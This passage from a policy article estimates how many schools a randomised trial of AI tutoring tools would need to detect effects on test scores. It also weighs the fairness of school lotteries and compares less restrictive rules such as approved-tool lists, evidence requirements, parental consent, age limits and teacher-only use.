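Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, *n* is the number of pupils tested in each school, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. *R*² is the share of the variation that pupils' earlier scores explain, and the formula assumes this share is the same between schools as within them. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* with the usual 5% two-sided test.

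Suppose researchers test 60 pupils per school, 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools, and earlier scores explain half the variation both between and within schools. The bracket is then 0.15 + 0.85/60, or about 0.164. Multiplying by 0.5 and by 31.4 (4 × 7.85) gives about 2.58. Dividing that by 0.10² gives 258, the number of schools needed to detect an effect of 0.10 SD.

| Effect to detect | Schools needed | Pupils tested | Share of New York's roughly 1,600 schools |
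|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 258 | About 15,500 | 16% |
| 0.06 SD | About 720 | About 43,000 | 45% |
| 0.05 SD | About 1,030 | About 62,000 | 64% |

The middle row shows the average effect of a rigorously tested school reform. New York is one of very few school systems large enough to detect an effect that small on its own, and even there it would be difficult, because the 1,600 schools cover all ages and many of them don't teach any given grade. The city has a little over 400 high schools, enough to detect an effect of about 0.08 SD if all of them took part.

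Testing more pupils in each school hardly helps, because pupils at the same school tend to score alike. Even with an unlimited number of pupils per school, the trial would need about 236 schools to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Low use of the tutor makes the effect much harder to detect. If only half the pupils use it and the rest gain nothing, an effect of 0.10 SD on users shrinks to an average of 0.05 SD across all pupils, and the trial needs four times as many schools.

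The existing pilots lack the lottery, but their size limits leave room for a trial in high schools. If 129 schools each used a tool with 60 pupils, 7,740 pupils would have access, less than a sixth of the 50,000 the city already allows. Sixty pupils make up two or three classes, within the limit of five per school.

The city could not test all five tools this way at once, because five groups of 129 schools and a shared comparison group would take 774 high schools, far more than it has. But it could test two tools with the same 258 schools by randomly assigning half to use Quill in English and the other half to use Edia in maths. The Edia schools would be the comparison group for reading, and the Quill schools for maths. This assumes that light use of Quill has no effect on maths scores, which seems safe. Every school would get a tool, so principals would have less reason to refuse.

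The same formula gives the number of schools a trial would need to meet a condition for lifting a ban. A city might require evidence that a tool does not lower scores by more than 0.05 SD. If the tool has no effect, a trial would need about 1,030 schools to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of that size. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.10 SD would take 258 schools. The number grows without limit as the permitted loss approaches zero, so no trial could prove that a tool with no effect does no harm at all. A trial needs fewer schools if the tool helps. For a tool that raises scores by 0.05 SD, 258 schools are enough to rule out a loss of 0.05 SD, because the true effect is 0.10 SD above the limit.

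### Is a lottery fair to children?

Campaigners in New York already object to the pilots as experiments on pupils. AIM for NYC's *Cancel the High School Pilots*, a petition to the mayor and chancellor, states that high-school pupils "are not guinea pigs for big tech" and should not have to test products to enrich billionaires. In October, Leonie Haimson's *Problematic ed tech products now approved for use for NYC schools* (2026) listed such products, including some approved for the pilots, and advised parents on how to push back. Drawing lots could seem even worse, because chance would decide which children face a risk or go without help.

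The usual reply is that introducing AI without random assignment also experiments on children, and adults learn less from it. Vital City's researcher thinks every American district is running some kind of experiment this year. Los Angeles is testing a complete ban, while Gwinnett County in Georgia has schools designed around AI. Neither district used random assignment, so neither will learn much about cause and effect, even though its pupils bear any risk.

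This reply is strong against anyone who would allow AI in all schools at once or let principals choose. It is weaker against campaigners who want no AI in any school, because a trial would expose some pupils whom a longer ban would protect. These campaigners can consistently reject both a trial and wider access, but they then need to say where evidence about younger children will come from, or accept that their ban has no evidence-based condition for ending.

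Doctors consider a lottery between treatments fair when experts don't know which is better. AI tutors for middle-school pupils roughly meet that condition, because the trials so far have found small gains or none. But there is already good evidence that teenagers learn less when a chatbot does the work, so no city should use a lottery to give six-year-olds a general-purpose chatbot that writes essays.

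Schools already use lotteries when they can't serve everyone at once. Tennessee allocated pre-kindergarten places that way, and New York uses random numbers in high-school admissions. An AI trial would need safeguards that admissions don't. Families should be able to refuse the tool, and the comparison can stay valid if researchers still count those pupils in their school's group. An outside team should run the tests and publish the results, good or bad. The city should decide in advance how large a loss on a midyear test would end the trial. These rules would answer part of the complaint about billionaires, because a company couldn't hide the results if its tool failed.

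### Less restrictive rules

Officials who let a ban end don't have to return to unrestricted use, and those who haven't yet imposed one have other choices.

| Rule | What it prevents | What officials can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved-tool list | Use of products that fail the official checks | Which tools schools use, if they report it |
| Evidence before purchase | Spending on tools without a good trial | A lot, if the trial tests similar pupils without the tool |
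| Parental consent | Use by children whose families object | How many families object |
| Age limit | Approved use by younger pupils | Little about the children below the limit |
| Teacher-only use | Pupils handing work to an AI tool supplied by the school | How teachers use AI, but not how pupils would |

The value of an approved-tool list depends on the checks behind it. New York already had an approval process for privacy and security, and the 38 flagged products had been allowed under the old rules. Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1227* (2026) takes a similar approach. It would require the state to write a framework for generative AI and every district to define permitted and prohibited uses, and it would allow the state to keep a list of approved tools. Suppliers would have to disclose whether a product uses machine learning, predictive analytics or generative AI, which might have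 spared New York some of the confusion over its list. But the bill does not require suppliers to show that pupils learn anything, and it gives parents a guidance document without a right to refuse.

ExcelinEd, the advocacy group that also drafts bans on cueing, has published a more detailed model. *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) would make suppliers keep records of pupils' chatbot conversations, which parents could ask to see, and report serious safety or privacy incidents within 72 hours. Suppliers would also have to document features that limit how much of an assignment the tool completes for a pupil. Teachers could switch the AI off for a particular task. The state would publish a list of reviewed tools and update its review criteria at least every two years.

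These rules fit the trial evidence better than a simple privacy check does, because they address offloading directly. The conversation records would also let researchers see whether pupils ask for explanations or just answers. However, the model covers only software designed to deliver instruction. General-purpose chatbots might therefore be exempt, although they are the kind of AI most clearly linked to lost learning. The model's "Educational Efficacy" section contains only a note that it is intentionally blank.

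Requiring evidence before purchase would fill that gap. The US Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 already ranks evidence for school programmes in four tiers, from a well-run randomised trial down to a reasoned argument that a programme should work. A district could require the top tier for any AI tool used by young children, with pupils taking the final test without the tool. This would give companies a reason to pay for trials, but also favour large companies that can afford them. The district could ask for a short repeat trial after a major model change.

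Requiring parental consent lets families who distrust the technology refuse it, whatever the trials show. It is a poor way to find out whether a tool works, because families who agree may differ from those who refuse. It also leaves the decision to parents who may know less about the product than the school does. ExcelinEd's model requires schools only to notify families in plain language, which is less work, but parents who object can do nothing except complain.

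Age limits match the evidence in one respect, since researchers know least about the youngest children. Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use and a 16-year-old can learn to use safely. Norway's limits follow the same idea. Age limits are easy to explain and to enforce on school accounts. But they can last indefinitely without producing evidence about whether to change them, because children below the limit aren't using the tools and those above it are too old to show how younger children would be affected.

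All three school systems now allow only teachers to use AI, at least where their youngest pupils are concerned. This gives teachers time to learn what AI gets wrong before they supervise children using it. But teachers' use of AI can still affect pupils, as the Turkish trial of a chatbot for teachers showed. A district that relies on this rule should check the worksheets teachers make with AI as well as the web filter that blocks pupils' access.
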